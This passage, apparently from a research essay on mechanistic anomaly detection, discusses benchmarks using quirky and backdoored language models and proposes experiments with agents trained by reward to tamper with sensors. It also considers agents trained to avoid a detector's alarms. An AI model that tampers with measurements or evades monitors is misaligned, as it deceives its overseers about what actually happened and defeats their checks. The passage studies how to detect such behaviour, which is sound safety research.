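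Benchmarks could also test interpretability methods. Jenner proposed judging sparse autoencoders by how much they improve anomaly detection, and on the quirky models they made almost no difference. (EleutherAI used autoencoders trained on the original Llama model, not on its quirky versions, so this wasn't a completely fair trial.)

The main argument against the programme is that any benchmark with known answers may be a bad proxy for the cases that matter. Jenner calls this a serious concern and recommends using many artificially hard benchmarks that isolate different difficulties. Work on the quirky models supports both the concern and the remedy. A detector that scored 0.94 looked promising until researchers changed the names and the model, but they found this weakness within two years because the test was easy to modify.

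Jenner also accepts that specialised methods might do better than general ones. Overseers of a real system may have a few failed tampering attempts or known anomalies to learn from, and it would be odd to ignore them.

### Agents that act over many steps

None of these experiments tested a policy that acts over many steps. A quirky model answers one question, a backdoored model gives one reply, and the tampering detectors classify fixed texts. Roger and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a policy to predict measurements and applying their techniques to the result, but they leave experiments with reinforcement learning agents to future work.

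A useful experiment would need an environment where the agent sees only the sensor readings but the researchers can record what really happened. Christiano's proposed grid world, with a robot, a pressure plate and two cameras, would work, as would coding tasks in an isolated system. The agent should learn to tamper with the sensors through training on reward, because a backdoor installed by hand may leave different traces.

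Researchers could then compare two agents that tamper equally often, one that represents the consequences of its actions and one that runs on learned responses. The methods used on the Sokoban agent could help confirm which agent represents consequences. If the reasoning about the two vault controllers is right, a detector that reads only the policy should do much better on the first agent, and adding an outside predictor should narrow the gap. If the detector did equally well on both, that would be good evidence that MAD can work on agents without represented predictions.

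The test set should also include good strategies that the agent never used on the trusted set. Otherwise a detector could succeed by flagging everything new.

Scoring would also have to change. If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate at each step and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 87% of 200-step episodes. An agent's early actions also change what it sees later, so one harmless departure from routine could make the rest of the episode look anomalous. Researchers would need to report how many whole episodes the detector flags wrongly, and whether it flags a bad one before the damage is done. They could then train the agent to avoid alarms and check against the recorded truth whether it tampers less or is only harder to catch.
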